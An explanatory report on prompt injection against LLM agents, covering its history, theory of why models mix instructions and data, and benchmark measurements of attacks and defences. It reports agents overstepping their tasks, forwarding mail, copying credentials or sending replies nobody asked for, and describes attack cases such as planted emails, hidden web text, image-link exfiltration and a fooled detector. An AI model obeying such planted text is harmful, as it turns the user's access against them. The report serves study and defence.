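# Prompt injection and the security risks of deploying LLM agents widely

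## What prompt injection is and what changes when a model can act

Prompt injection is an attack on software that runs on a large language model (LLM), a program that reads text and writes more text in reply. The attacker writes text that the model will process, such as a web page to summarise or an email to answer, and that text changes what the model does. If the model can only reply, the result is a bad reply, but if it can also send mail, run code or move money, the attacker gains some of the user's powers without needing the user's password.

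Simon Willison, a programmer who helped create the Django web framework, popularized the name "prompt injection" in September 2022 and has kept a running record of the attack since. It still had no dependable fix in October 2025, when Dane Stuckey, OpenAI's chief information security officer, called it "a frontier, unsolved security problem" in a post that Willison quotes in *Prompt injection* (2025).

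### One text, several authors

Developers give an LLM instructions in ordinary English, and their application joins those instructions to the text the model should work on. *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3* (Willison, 2022) describes a translation service built on GPT-3, OpenAI's language model at the time, that pasted the user's text after a one-sentence instruction. Today's applications combine more pieces of text in the same way. The result is the context window, the single sequence of text that the model reads at one time.

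When a user asks an email assistant to summarize their inbox, the software fetches the emails and pastes their full text into the model's context window. The context window also holds the user's request and the developer's instructions (the "system prompt"), which describe the assistant's job and the tools it may use. Anyone who knows the user's address could have written the emails, so they are untrusted content, meaning text in the context window that someone other than the developer or the user could have written or altered. Most untrusted content is harmless, but the application can't know in advance which text is.

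Chat models use markers to separate the developer's text from the user's. Willison (2023), in *Prompt injection*, tested these markers on GPT-4. He put a translation task in the system prompt, then entered a user message formatted to look like a new system prompt with a different task. GPT-4 did the different task. This single success against a 2023 model is weak evidence about 2026 models, whose makers train them to resist such tricks. But it shows that the way models process text can lead them to respond to text that merely resembles a marker.

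### How text becomes action

A language model needs other software to carry out actions such as searching a user's email. The developer tells the model to request each action in a fixed format, known as a tool call. Ordinary software detects the request in the model's output, runs the search, and adds the results to the context window. An LLM agent is a model that uses tools this way in a loop, so that its output causes actions and the results return to it as text. Many agents find their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a widely used standard for connecting to outside tools and reading their descriptions. Those descriptions, which a stranger may have written, also enter the context window as text.

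For the inbox summary, the loop runs as follows:

1. The model reads the developer's instructions and the user's request, and writes a tool call to fetch recent mail.
2. The software runs the call with the user's account and pastes in the emails.
3. One email, from a stranger, contains a request addressed to the assistant: forward the user's most interesting recent mail to an outside address, then delete the traces.
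4. The model reads the whole sequence and writes its next output.

At that last step, the model may mention the odd request in its summary, ignore it, or write a tool call that forwards the mail. The software would carry out that call because it is well-formed and looks the same as a forward the user wanted. Scanning incoming mail for tool-call syntax doesn't help, because the stranger writes plain English and the model turns it into a command.

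A rule against acting on anything in an email would stop the attack, but it would also disable much of the product. Willison gives the example of a user who wants the assistant to update a to-do list with the action items from Julia's latest message. To do that, the assistant has to take some direction from Julia's text.

Willison posed the forwarding case in April 2023 as a question about a prototype by Justin Alvey, a voice-driven assistant that searched email and sent replies. He didn't try it on the prototype, but he ran a related test on ChatGPT with a plugin for Datasette, his own database tool. ChatGPT pulled user records from a database and put them in a web link. He typed the request himself, so the test showed that ChatGPT could complete the steps, but not whether a stranger's email would trigger them. Researchers have since made deployed products fail in just this way.

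### The same email and three assistants

Suppose first that the user pastes the stranger's email into a chatbot with no mailbox or tools. It can't carry out the request to forward mail. The reply may be wrong or strange (Willison's translator answered in pirate English), but only the user sees it. Willison thinks such cases hardly matter, which seems right as long as nobody relies on the answer.

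A read-only assistant can open the mailbox but has no tool for sending, so it can't forward the mail as the stranger asked. It can still misreport the inbox, and it may be able to leak mail through the screen. Many applications display links and images that the model writes, and a web address can carry data inside it. A model that has read a private email can therefore write an image link that points to the attacker's server and includes the email's contents. When the application loads the image, it sends those contents to the attacker, and the user needn't click on anything. This is exfiltration, moving private data to a place the attacker can read. Willison (2026) recounts a case from January 2026 in which a planted email caused a commercial mail product to leak the contents of dozens of other messages this way, after the user had asked only for a summary. Whether an assistant is really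 read-only depends on the whole application, including what it displays.

If the assistant can send mail, the stranger's request can succeed exactly as written. The user gave the assistant access to their mail, and the assistant uses that access on behalf of a stranger who has none. Security researchers call this kind of program a confused deputy, meaning one that is tricked into using its privileges for someone who lacks them. The request looks to the mail server like a logged-in user forwarding a message, which no rule forbids. If the assistant can also delete mail, it could remove the evidence, and the user may never find out.

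The traditional precaution is least privilege, which means giving a component only the access its task needs. An assistant that only summarises doesn't need a tool for sending messages. If the task does require sending them, the software can ask the user to approve each one. In 2023, Willison called this the best defence available but expected it to work badly, because people who see the same dialog all day learn to click OK.

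### Direct injection, indirect injection and jailbreaking

The first public demonstrations were of direct injection, in which the attacker types into the application. In September 2022, Riley Goodside told GPT-3 to translate a text into French, and the text contained an order to ignore the translation and output a taunt. GPT-3 output the taunt, and did so again after Goodside added a warning to the instructions that the text might contain tricks. Within days, Twitter users did the same to a recruitment startup's bot that answered tweets about remote work, and got it to reveal its instructions. Direct injection overrides what the developer wants, so even the user's text is untrusted from the developer's point of view.

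Preamble had already reported the vulnerability privately to OpenAI on 3 May 2022, as documented in its *Declassifying the Responsible Disclosure of the Prompt Injection Attack Vulnerability of GPT-3* (2022). Ten days later, a Twitter user, @himbodhisattva, publicly asked whether a "prompt-injection attack" was possible, and Willison (2025) credits that user with coining the term. In November 2022, Fábio Perez and Ian Ribeiro, in *Ignore Previous Prompt*, sorted the attacks by aim into goal hijacking, which diverts the model to another task, and prompt leaking, which extracts the developer's instructions.

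In 2023, Kai Greshake and colleagues showed that an attacker could place instructions in content that a model fetches, and named this indirect prompt injection. In one of their demonstrations, which Willison describes, they hid invisible text in a web page. Microsoft's Bing Chat, a browser assistant that could read the page the user had open, then tried to get the user's name and offer a link that would send it to the attacker. The attacker here never interacts with the application directly, and the victim is the user. The stranger's email in the inbox is also an indirect injection. Indirect injection is the more worrying form for agents because their job is to fetch content.

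Jailbreaking differs from prompt injection, though people confuse them often enough that Willison (2024) wrote a post to correct the mistake. A user jailbreaks a model by getting it to break its own rules, for instance by explaining how to make napalm, and this requires no third party. Willison says prompt injection instead targets the applications that people build on models, through the untrusted text that those applications mix with trusted text. A filter trained to spot jailbreaks may miss a stranger's injected request to forward an email, because forwarding email is a routine task that the model's rules allow.

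Prompt injection and jailbreaking overlap. Some applications keep their safety rules in the system prompt, where an injection can override them, and some jailbreaking techniques also defeat defences against injection. *The terminology problem causing security teams real risks*, an article by the vendor Pillar Security, reports that two standard references classify jailbreaking as a type of prompt injection. These are the list of LLM risks from OWASP, a software security foundation, and ATLAS, a catalogue of attacks on AI systems from the research organisation MITRE. A figure for "prompt injection" may therefore include jailbreaking.

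Some incidents fall outside the term. In June 2026 Willison described how hackers took over Instagram accounts by asking Meta's support chatbot to link the accounts to a new email address. He thought this hardly qualified as prompt injection. The chatbot's job included the power to hand over accounts, so the hackers didn't have to divert it from that job.

### How researchers score attacks and defences

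Attacks are usually measured by their attack success rate, the share of attempts that reach the attacker's goal. The rate means little unless it is reported with the model, the set of tasks, the attacker and the scoring rule. For example, an attack that gets the assistant to draft the forward but not send it may count as a success in one test and a failure in another. An assistant that refuses to open any email would have an attack success rate of zero but be useless, so researchers also need to know the agent's utility, the share of legitimate tasks it completes with or without a defence or an attack.

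One popular defence is a guard model, a separate classifier or language model that inspects inputs or outputs for signs of attack. Marco Buono found a weakness in this defence within days of the first demonstrations of prompt injection. He prompted a model to detect injections, then gave it a planted text that included a message telling the detector to report that all was well, and it did. This was a simple adaptive attack, one that the attacker designs or adjusts with knowledge of the defence. One example against a 2022 model isn't enough to estimate how often modern guards fail, but it shows why testing a defence only with ready-made attacks can make it look more effective than it is.

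### What an attacker can gain

The inbox example most clearly shows the harm of leaked data, whether the mail leaves through a forwarded message, a link or an image. Unauthorised actions include anything else the agent's tools allow, such as deleting the user's messages or running a program on the user's computer. An attacker who only wants to destroy something doesn't need a way to get data out.

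Injections that only alter a model's answers sound milder, and they work even if the model has no tools. The researcher Mark Riedl put white text on the white background of his web page, asking Bing to mention that he was an expert on time travel, and Bing began to describe him that way. A shop could bias a product comparison in the same way. Stuckey also lists attacks that try to bias an agent's opinion while it shops. The user sees a fluent answer and has little reason to doubt it.

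The effects of an injection can also persist. Some assistants save notes about the user between conversations. If planted text causes the assistant to save a note, that note will enter the context window of later conversations, even after the email is gone. Injected instructions can persist in ordinary files as well. Willison reports that in July 2026 Håkon Måløy showed that hidden instructions in a Word document could lead Microsoft's Copilot to copy them into the next document it helped write, from which they could spread further in the same way.

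A defence against one of these harms may not prevent the others. OpenAI's Lockdown Mode, which reached ordinary ChatGPT accounts in June 2026, limits the outbound requests that could carry data to an attacker. OpenAI warns on its help page that planted text can still affect the accuracy of an answer.

### Is it a new class of vulnerability?

Security experts distinguish a single bug from a vulnerability class, which is a recurring flaw with a common cause. A familiar example is SQL injection, named after the language programs use to send commands to databases. A poorly written website looks up a customer by pasting the name a visitor typed between two quotation marks in a ready-made command. If the visitor types a quotation mark, it ends the name early, and the database treats the rest of the entry as part of the command, which could then delete the customer table. The same flaw appears on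 many websites because their programs build commands by joining their own text to text from strangers.

The fix is equally general. In a parameterised query, the program sends the database a command with a gap in it and supplies the name separately. The database then treats the name only as data, whatever characters it contains. Any competent programmer can apply this fix, but many developers still don't. SQL injection has been discussed since the late 1990s, and it still ranked second in MITRE's 2025 list of the most dangerous software weaknesses.

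Willison liked the name "prompt injection" because of this parallel, and in his first post he hoped for the same fix, with separate slots for instructions and data. Niel Thiart pointed out that one GPT-3 model already had two such slots, and attacks placed in the data slot still worked. Four days after that first post, in *I don't know how to solve prompt injection*, Willison (2022) wrote that he knew how to beat SQL injection but had "no idea how to reliably beat prompt injection". By April 2023 he thought the two-slot fix would be extremely difficult, if not impossible, on the current architecture of language models.

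Prompt injection has much in common with older security flaws. SQL injection also comes from joining instructions and data in the same text, and confused deputy problems predate language models. If someone can build a language model that reliably keeps instructions and data apart, prompt injection will eventually have its equivalent of the parameterised query, and the remaining work will be to get developers to use it. Otherwise, every application that lets a model read strangers' text will inherit the flaw, and developers will only be able to limit what else the model can access.

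## Theory: why models do not reliably separate instructions from data

A parameterised query prevents SQL injection because the database parses the command, including which table to search and what to compare, before it adds the visitor's text as a value. If a visitor types a command to delete the customer table, the database just searches for a customer with that text as their name. This defence works however the attack is worded, because it doesn't depend on recognising the attack.

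A language model has no step that separates instructions from data. Software splits all the text in the context window into tokens (words or pieces of words) and looks up a list of numbers, called an embedding, for each one. The word "forward" has the same embedding in the user's request as in a stranger's email. The embeddings then pass through a stack of layers. In each layer, a calculation called attention updates every token's numbers with information from the tokens before it. How much information comes from each earlier token depends on a comparison of the two tokens' numbers. Zhang, Huang and Gu point out in *Origin Is All You Need* (2026) that nothing in this comparison records where a token came from.

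To tell instructions from data, the model can use the order of the tokens and the markers that separate the developer's text from the user's. But it processes these clues in the same calculation as the rest of its input, and it has to learn from examples how much weight to give them.

### The NCSC's argument

David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), thinks prompt injection may never be fixed the way SQL injection was. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, which the NCSC published in December 2025, he argues that the fix for SQL injection enforces a distinction database engines already make between carrying out instructions and storing data. A language model only predicts the next token from all the text so far. Developers who train a model to favour instructions, or who mark part of the text as data, are trying to add a distinction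 that the underlying technology lacks.

David C suggests treating the model as an "inherently confusable deputy". Developers can repair an ordinary confused deputy, for instance by making the privileged program check whose request it is carrying out. If the program is a language model, that check relies on the same model the attacker is trying to confuse. He therefore advises developers to reduce the likelihood and impact of attacks rather than wait for a fix.

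He is right to hedge his claim ("very possible", "a good chance"), because "it only predicts the next token" describes what a model outputs and doesn't settle what it can learn. Models learn to tell French from English although nothing in their architecture labels languages. They might also learn to tell instructions from data, and researchers can measure how well they have learned to do so.

### The separation score

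The first formal measure came from Zverev, Abdelnabi and colleagues (2024), in *Can LLMs Separate Instructions from Data?* They treat a model as a function g with two inputs, an instruction and some data. They take a task s, a piece of data d and a short extra instruction x, the probe. They run the model once with the probe in the data and once with the probe in the instruction, and compare the outputs:

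sep(g) = average of D( g(s, x + d), g(s + x, d) )

D is any measure of how much two probability distributions differ. A model that joins its two inputs into one scores zero, because its output can't depend on which input contained the probe.

Nobody can compute this directly, because a model has too many possible outputs. Zverev and colleagues instead chose probes with a one-word answer that would rarely appear by chance. In one example, the task is to judge whether a company report is positive or negative, and the report ends with a request to say what a group of crows is called. If "murder" appears in the output, the model has answered the probe. Among the probes that the model answers when they are in the instruction, the practical score is the share it ignores when they are in the data. The utility score is the share of probes in the instruction that the model answers.

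The test covered nine models and 9,160 examples. GPT-4 scored 20.8%, so it usually answered questions like the one about crows. Gemma-2B, a small Google model, scored highest at 73.2%, but it answered only 36.7% of the probes it was supposed to answer. Telling GPT-4 clearly which block of text was data raised its score to 95.3%. For the seven models that could be fine-tuned (trained further on examples of the desired behaviour), fine-tuning raised the average score from 37.5% to 95.5%, but the average share of probes they answered when they were supposed to fell from 67.8% to 50.0%.

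The low first scores are partly due to the test's design. The researchers put the data in the user's turn, which developers train chat models to obey. GPT-4 also wrote much of the test set, which may have raised its own score. The models are old now, and a harmless question about crows is weak evidence of how well a model resists an attacker. The definition has remained more useful than the scores, because later researchers have used it to test new designs.

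### What models use to judge who is speaking

A model that ignores an injected command may have detected that the command came from a web page, or it may have matched the command to attacks in its training data. The second kind of resistance fails when a new attack does not resemble those attacks.

In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) tested whether role markers govern a model's internal state. They put identical passages of web text inside the markers for five roles, including user and tool output, and trained a simple classifier to identify the role from the model's internal numbers. Only the markers varied, so the classifier could learn nothing else. They then put text written by real users inside tool-output markers. If the markers did govern the internal state, the classifier should have reported tool output. In four open models, it gave "user"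 a probability of 76% to 88%, and "tool" never reached 20%.

This internal confusion also predicted whether attacks succeeded. In 1,000 attempts to make an agent upload a private file, Ye and colleagues kept the command the same and varied the text that introduced it. The attack worked 2% of the time in the group where the command registered least strongly as user text, and 70% in the group where it registered most strongly. An introduction that claims to come from the user might also help the attack for some other reason, but the link held after they controlled for which role the introduction claimed. They conclude that current models resist attacks by memorizing known ones. Four models of 20 to 120 billion parameters are limited evidence for that conclusion, and the test would be worth repeating on the largest commercial models.

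### The inseparability theorem

Experiments like these can't rule out that better training will solve the problem. *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models* (Pant, Lohani and Kumar, 2026) claims to prove that it won't. The paper is a June 2026 preprint by independent researchers and has not been peer reviewed.

The analysis starts with an abstract agent called the prompted action model. It has a vocabulary of tokens, one embedding function for all of them, a set of possible actions, and a function that maps the embedded text to a probability for each action. The input is a trusted text s followed by an untrusted text u. Some actions count as control decisions: refusing, authorising a tool call, choosing which policy applies, and writing to memory.

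They then define the property they want, Semantic-Faithful Control (SFC). An agent has SFC if, for any two untrusted texts that mean the same thing for the task, it gives each control decision exactly the same probability whichever text it reads. For example, an agent with SFC is equally likely to authorise a stranger's request to forward mail whether the request is in plain English or in base64, a standard way of encoding data as text.

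The proof begins with provenance, meaning where a token came from. Suppose someone picks a trusted or an untrusted token by tossing a coin and shows a guesser only the model's internal numbers for it. The lowest error rate any guesser can achieve is

P = 1/2 (1 − TV)

TV is the total variation distance between the distributions of numbers that trusted and untrusted text produce. It is 0 if the two distributions are identical and 1 if they don't overlap. If TV is 0.98, then P = 1/2 × (1 − 0.98) = 0.01, so even the best guesser is wrong 1% of the time. For raw embeddings, TV must be below 1 because both kinds of text contain words like "the" and "write". For deeper layers, where each token's numbers also reflect its context, Pant and colleagues assume that some overlap remains.

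That 1% concerns a guess about a randomly drawn token, whereas an attacker chooses text to mislead the model. A wrong guess about one token also need not produce a tool call, and a tool call can occur even when the guess is right. The model's attack success rate could therefore be far higher or lower than 1%.

Control-path exposure arises because attention mixes information from earlier tokens, including untrusted ones, into the model's choice of action. If a stranger's email gets any weight, it enters the calculation that authorises tool calls. Any useful assistant has this exposure, since a model that gave the email no weight couldn't summarise it.

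The last part is the finite-coverage argument. The same request can take endless forms, such as paraphrases, translations, lookalike characters, base64, or a version with a string of nonsense added at the end, but developers can train and test on only finitely many of them. Correct behaviour on those forms doesn't guarantee correct behaviour on a new one, because nothing in the architecture forces the model to treat them alike. Pant and colleagues conclude that no mechanism inside the shared model can guarantee SFC, and therefore that none can perfectly prevent prompt injection.

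### Problems with the proof

The final "therefore" doesn't follow, because a proof about SFC isn't yet a proof about prompt injection. Pant and colleagues allow the meaning of untrusted text to affect control decisions, since an agent has to be able to refuse harmful requests. An agent that forwards the user's mail whenever an email contains a request to do so, in any wording, language or code, has perfect SFC because it treats every form of the request alike, but it obeys any stranger who makes the request. Conversely, an agent that ignores every injected command but sometimes misses a real request because the user made a typo is safe from injection, even though it lacks SFC.

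SFC is also extremely strict. An agent violates it if the probability that it authorises a forward is one in a billion for one wording and two in a billion for another, even though nobody would worry about that agent.

The proof also has a gap. Pant and colleagues show that training on some forms of a request doesn't certify the model's behaviour on a new form, and then write that SFC fails on the new form. But a model can behave correctly without being certified to do so. They cite earlier work for real failures, in which nonsense strings added to harmful requests made several safety-trained models comply. This is good evidence that such failures happen, though it comes from jailbreaking rather than prompt injection.

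The evidence for the overlap assumption is weaker than it seems. The preprint compares the activations of Llama 3.1 8B, a small Meta model, on 300 system prompts and 300 user messages, using a measure called maximum mean discrepancy. The gap was 0.61 at the first layer measured, 0.91 at layer 8 and 0.76 at layer 31. Two groups can be close on this measure without overlapping, so these values don't show that TV is below 1. The texts also differed in subject and style, which could account for much of the gap. In a separate test of five injection techniques on Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B, both models refused the harmful request every time. Their replies changed in length and tone, which only confirms the undisputed point that injected text affects the output.

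Finite training still can't guarantee that a model will resist every wording of an injected command, and nothing else in a standard model guarantees it. This weaker claim is close to David C's position and applies only to the model itself. Pant and colleagues exclude systems in which external software sets the permissions. According to *Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation* (2025), most such designs keep untrusted text away from the component that chooses actions.

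*The Defense Trilemma* (2026) gives an impossibility proof for a different target, a wrapper that rewrites prompts before the model reads them. The proof assumes that the wrapper gives similar prompts similar rewrites and leaves safe prompts unchanged. Because the safe prompts form a region that doesn't include its own edge, the wrapper must also leave some prompt on that edge unchanged. If danger also rises steeply enough beyond the edge, a patch of unsafe prompts gets through. The proof covers only continuous wrappers, which make no sudden jumps, on a connected space of prompts. It doesn't cover a guard model that blocks some prompts outright, because blocking introduces such a jump.

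### Giving the model a record of origin

If tokens carry no record of their source, researchers can try adding one. In *ASIDE*, Zverev, Kortukov and colleagues (2025) rotated the embedding of every data token by 90 degrees, so that "forward" has a different embedding in an email than in an instruction. They then fine-tuned six models on ordinary tasks, without any examples of attacks. Separation scores were 12.3 to 44.1 percentage points higher than for the same models using markers alone. The average attack success rate fell from 14.7% to 4.9% on one benchmark of indirect injections in text, but only from 45.6% to 28.1% on another.

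ASIDE also shows that a model can have a record of each token's origin and not act on it. In the ASIDE version of Llama 3.1 8B, a classifier could tell instruction tokens from data tokens with 100% accuracy from the first layer, so the provenance error there is effectively zero. Yet attacks on that second benchmark succeeded 41.3% of the time, compared with 43.3% for the model without the rotation. Pant and colleagues name ASIDE as an example of the separation their theorem calls for, so a design can evidently provide that separation and still be easy to attack.

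One possible reason is that the signal fades on its way through the layers. Kariyappa and Suh (2025), in *Stronger Enforcement of Instruction Hierarchy via Augmented Intermediate Representations*, therefore added a privilege label at every layer. They tested it with an attack that uses the model's internals to search for a string of tokens that makes the model print a chosen word. Against three models without defensive training, the attack worked in 77.5% to 99.5% of cases. Training the models to prefer the user's instruction over an injected one reduced this to between 13% and 32% with ordinary markers, and to between 1.6% and 5.2% with labels at every layer. They claim no formal guarantee and tested only single exchanges, so agents with tools may do worse.

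In September 2026, Zhang and colleagues presented a design that modifies the model's attention. The application labels each token as coming from the developer, the model, the user or an outside source, and a learned penalty reduces how much the model's own output tokens attend to outside content. They report near-zero attack success on four sets of indirect injections, and that the design remained robust against attackers with full access to the model.

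These results are the best reason to doubt that the problem is permanent. However, they come from the designers' own tests, and the tests of ASIDE and of Kariyappa and Suh's method used models of at most 13 billion parameters. Labels of this kind also can't show which outside content the assistant should take direction from. Julia's email, from which the user wants a to-do list, and the stranger's email get the same label because both come from outside.

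### Would perfect separation be enough?

Sahar Abdelnabi co-wrote the 2024 paper on the separation score, but in *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections* (2026), she and Eugene Bagdasarian argue that separation is the wrong goal for advanced agents. They give the example of an email that asks for a travel refund and adds that the head of department has approved it. The email contains no hidden command, and the right response depends on whether the approval is real. An agent can't process honest refund requests if it ignores such statements, but it will also pay dishonest ones if it believes them.

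Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian build on contextual integrity, Helen Nissenbaum's theory that a flow of information is appropriate if it fits the norms of its setting, such as norms about who sends it, who receives it and on what authority. An attacker can always supply a false detail that would make the requested action appropriate if it were true. In an argument they describe as informal, they claim that no fixed policy can stop all such attacks without also blocking some legitimate requests.

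They also ran an experiment with 4,200 pairs of business emails. The emails in each pair differed in one clause. For example, one falsely claimed that company policy had already authorised the assistant to send acknowledgements, while the other said only that an automated reply would be fine. The user had asked only for a summary, but Llama 3.3 70B, a larger Meta model, sent a reply in 54.0% of cases with the false claim and 49.8% without it. A version of the same model trained against prompt injection replied more often, in 88.2% and 85.1% of cases respectively. Meta's two Prompt Guard classifiers barely distinguished the two kinds of email.

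The false claim made little difference here, so this is weak evidence that false claims are what makes agents fail. The bigger failure was that both models sent replies when the user had asked for a summary. Training against injection made this worse, which suggests that it can teach a model to resist typical attack phrases without teaching it whose permission it needs.

The refund argument applies to people as well as language models. A human clerk can't spot a false approval by reading it either, so the clerk phones the head of department. An agent could check the approval against a record, and the impossibility argument covers only an agent that has no such evidence when it decides.

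### A new flaw or an old one?

Pant and colleagues compare prompt injection to the buffer overflow. Ordinary computers keep programs and data in the same memory. If a program copies in more input than it has room for, the excess overwrites neighbouring memory, and an attacker can make the processor run it as code. Engineers needed about three decades to contain this. In 1998 they added checks that detect overwritten memory, and from 2003 they added processors that could mark memory as data-only. They also randomised memory addresses and eventually introduced languages that prevent the error.

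David C groups buffer overflows with SQL injection and thinks prompt injection is different. He has the stronger argument here, because a processor never executes memory that it marks as data only. ASIDE adds a similar mark to tokens, but a trained model only tends to treat the marked tokens as data.

The buffer overflow is still a useful precedent because attackers found a way around data-only memory. They stopped supplying code and instead sent data that made the program run its existing code in a harmful order. The false refund approval works in much the same way. It gets the agent to do one of its normal jobs when it shouldn't, without the attacker having to plant a command.

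Prompt injection looks like an old kind of flaw, the confused deputy, in a new component. Unlike earlier deputies, a language model takes both instructions and data in ordinary language, which has no grammar that distinguishes them. Developers therefore can't use the usual repair, though they can still take the usual precautions, such as least privilege. David C's main worry about the name is that developers who hear "injection" may expect a patch. He recalls that SQL databases had become a core part of many websites before most developers dealt with SQL injection, and that a decade of breaches followed.

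### Impossible to eliminate, possible to make rare

None of these arguments sets a minimum attack success rate. Even if nobody can guarantee a rate of zero, the actual rate could be one in ten or one in a billion. Pant and colleagues say they don't consider all defences equally ineffective. Kariyappa and Suh's results show how far training and design can change the rate, at least for small models and a simple attack. David C recommends techniques that make injection harder. He is wary of filters that block known attack phrases, because an attacker can always find another wording, and of products that claim to stop injection altogether.

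Whether an attack's success rate is low enough depends on how often an attacker can try. If an attack works 1% of the time and the attempts are independent, 100 attempts give a 63% chance of at least one success (1 − 0.99^100). At 0.1%, the chance is still about 10%. Real attempts are seldom independent, because an attacker who can see what failed will change the next one. David C thinks an attacker will probably need several tries, and that defenders may detect the failed tool calls in the logs before one works.

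## Benchmark experiments: how often planted instructions succeed

Theory sets no minimum attack success rate, so researchers have to measure how often attacks succeed. They usually use a benchmark, a fixed set of test cases that they can run on many models.

A typical test case starts with a legitimate task, such as summarising the user's inbox. Researchers plant an instruction where the agent will read it, such as an email from a stranger asking the agent to forward mail. When the agent stops, they check whether it forwarded the mail, which counts towards the attack success rate, and whether the user got a correct summary, which counts towards utility. They also run the task without the planted email, because an agent that can't do the task may look safe only because it never reached the attack.

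Much of this work follows AgentDojo, which Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues published in 2024. It gives an agent simulated tools for banking, travel, office work and the workplace chat program Slack. The agent's tool calls change the simulated accounts, so a script can check whether money moved. *Will the User Ever Know?* (Lee, Kim and Lee, 2026) used a version with 949 pairs of a user's task and an attacker's goal.

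AgentDojo's original scores are out of date because they describe the models of 2024. Its built-in attack, which poses as an urgent message from the user, has also become less effective against some newer models. In *AutoDojo*, Ma, Li and colleagues (2026) found that it succeeded in only 0.3% of cases on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model, without any defence. Even a defence that did nothing would therefore look nearly perfect in this test on that model.

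The built-in attack still works on other models, but its success rate depends on the tasks. Lee and colleagues measured a rate of 19.6% over all 949 pairs on GPT-4o-mini, an older OpenAI model. Ma and colleagues sorted the tasks into three groups and found a rate of 43.3% on the same model even in the least vulnerable group. They left out the office tasks, which make up 560 of the 949 pairs, and this may explain much of the difference.

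### INFUSE: agents at a terminal

*INFUSE* (Nguyen, Guo and colleagues, October 2026) tests agents that work at a command line. Each model's only tool was a shell command, which it could write once per turn and which software ran in an isolated container. The 40 tasks include fixing bugs, organising files and deploying software. The 56 attack scenarios aim to steal or alter data, gain privileges, disable safeguards or install harmful software. The researchers planted each instruction where the agent was likely to come across it, such as in a file or the output of a command. In one scenario, a comment in a script contains an instruction to upload the user's private SSH key, which can give the attacker access to other computers.

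Nguyen and colleagues tested 19 models in 41,824 attacked runs, 26,220 of them without a defence. GPT-4o-mini read the record of each run and judged whether the planted text had influenced what the agent did. Separately, a fixed script checked for traces such as a stolen file or a changed credential. Without defences, the average attack success rate across the models was 19.6% according to GPT-4o-mini and 15.4% according to the script.

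The judge's rates ranged from 3.2% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 41.9% for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite Preview, a small Google model. Sonnet's runs hit a spending limit and stopped early, so the 3.2% isn't good evidence that it resists attacks. The script found signs of success in 11.4% of Sonnet's runs.

No model explicitly refused a planted command in more than 1% of runs, though an agent that silently ignores the command doesn't count as refusing. The low refusal rate suggests that users would seldom learn of an attempted attack from the agent.

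Compromised agents often appear to be working carefully. In one run, the task was to remove weak cryptography from a project, and a fake audit notice stated that the agent first had to verify the user's cloud credentials. GPT-4o-mini read the credentials, copied them into a project file and returned to the cryptography task. GPT-5 also often treated planted instructions as prerequisites. The judge counted 26.3% of GPT-5's attacked runs as compromised, yet GPT-5 completed the user's task in 94.3% of all attacked runs, so a completed task does not show that the agent resisted the attack.

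The success rate also varied between tasks, from 4.6% for an image-processing task to 51.6% for a technical writing task. Agents weren't reliably more careful with security work, and the rates on two such tasks were 36.5% and 49.1%. The overall rate of 19.6% therefore depends on INFUSE's mix of tasks, and a company that uses agents mainly for one kind of work could see a very different rate.

### How the judge changes the score

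The judge and the script disagreed on 10.8% of all attacked runs. In about three quarters of these disagreements, the judge reported a compromise and the script did not. Nguyen and colleagues read a sample of the disagreements. In most of the sampled cases where only the judge reported a compromise, the agent had started to follow the planted instruction but had not finished. In most of those where only the script reported one, the agent's ordinary work happened to match a pattern in the script.

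The choice of scorer can change how a model compares with the others. GPT-5.4 resisted planted instructions better than average when the judge scored the attacks (12.6% succeeded), but worse than average when the script did (19.6%).

To check the judge, GPT-4o-mini, three people labelled 219 runs without seeing its verdicts. It missed 24 of the 60 runs in which they thought the agent had complied. A panel of three models from different companies agreed with the people far more closely. The researchers had picked many of the 219 runs because the panel disagreed about them, so the judge's error rate there doesn't apply to the whole benchmark. On a larger sample of 2,996 runs, the panel's majority found slightly fewer compromises than GPT-4o-mini did, 17.6% against 19.5%, so the judge's misses don't show that the 19.6% is too low.

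### Defences on the hardest cases

Nguyen and colleagues compared five defences on five models, using 20 attacks and up to ten tasks on which agents were especially vulnerable. They chose these tasks because a defence can only be tested where attacks would otherwise succeed. Because of this choice, attacks succeeded 58.2% of the time without a defence, about three times the average for the whole benchmark.

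| Defence | Average attack success |
|---|---|
| None | 58.2% |
| Llama Guard, a guard model | 44.0% |
| Qwen Guard, a guard model | 43.8% |
| Paraphrasing text before the agent reads it | 41.9% |
| Labels around untrusted text, with a warning | 25.7% |
| Hardened instructions | 14.3% |

The hardened instructions put the user's task in brackets and tell the model to follow only what is inside them. A reminder follows every piece of text that the agent reads. These changes take almost no effort to add, but their effect on the share of tasks completed varied by model. It rose by 42.4 percentage points for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, perhaps because attacks no longer diverted it from the task, and fell by 16.9 points for Gemma 3 12B, an open Google model. The rule to follow only bracketed text also interferes with requests like the to-do list from Julia's email.

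The poor result for guard models deserves some caution, because Llama Guard and Qwen Guard are designed to detect harmful chat, and a planted request to change a configuration file does not resemble it. The comparison is also uneven, because the other three defences were tested on only seven of the ten tasks for four of the models.

Training models to resist injection worked better. On a broader set of tasks, attacks succeeded 29.6% of the time against Llama 3.3 70B and 7.8% against Meta SecAlign, a version trained this way. But Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian's email experiment showed that a model can resist planted commands and still have poor judgement about permission.

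### From the test harness to commercial coding agents

A harness is the software that runs a model in a loop and connects it to its tools. INFUSE used Mini-SWE-Agent, a simple harness that gives the model only a shell. Commercial coding agents such as Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex CLI give the model structured tools instead.

Nguyen and colleagues took attacks that had succeeded in Mini-SWE-Agent and replayed them in the two products with the same model and task. The attacks worked again in 102 of 456 replays, or 22.4%.

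The replays included only attacks that had already worked in Mini-SWE-Agent, so their success rate is not the overall rate at which attacks on these products succeed. For GPT-5.4, 15.0% of the attacks in this set worked in Mini-SWE-Agent, and 16.0% of the successes that the researchers replayed worked again in Codex CLI. Multiplying the two gives about 2.4% of all attempts. This is a rough lower estimate, because some attacks that failed in Mini-SWE-Agent might have worked in Codex CLI.

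The samples are also small. In Claude Code, 28% of the 25 replays with Claude Haiku 4.5 succeeded (95% confidence interval 14% to 48%). The other two models tested in Claude Code came from OpenAI and Google, and most people wouldn't use an Anthropic product that way. Still, the replays show that a model's result doesn't reliably carry over to a product that contains it.

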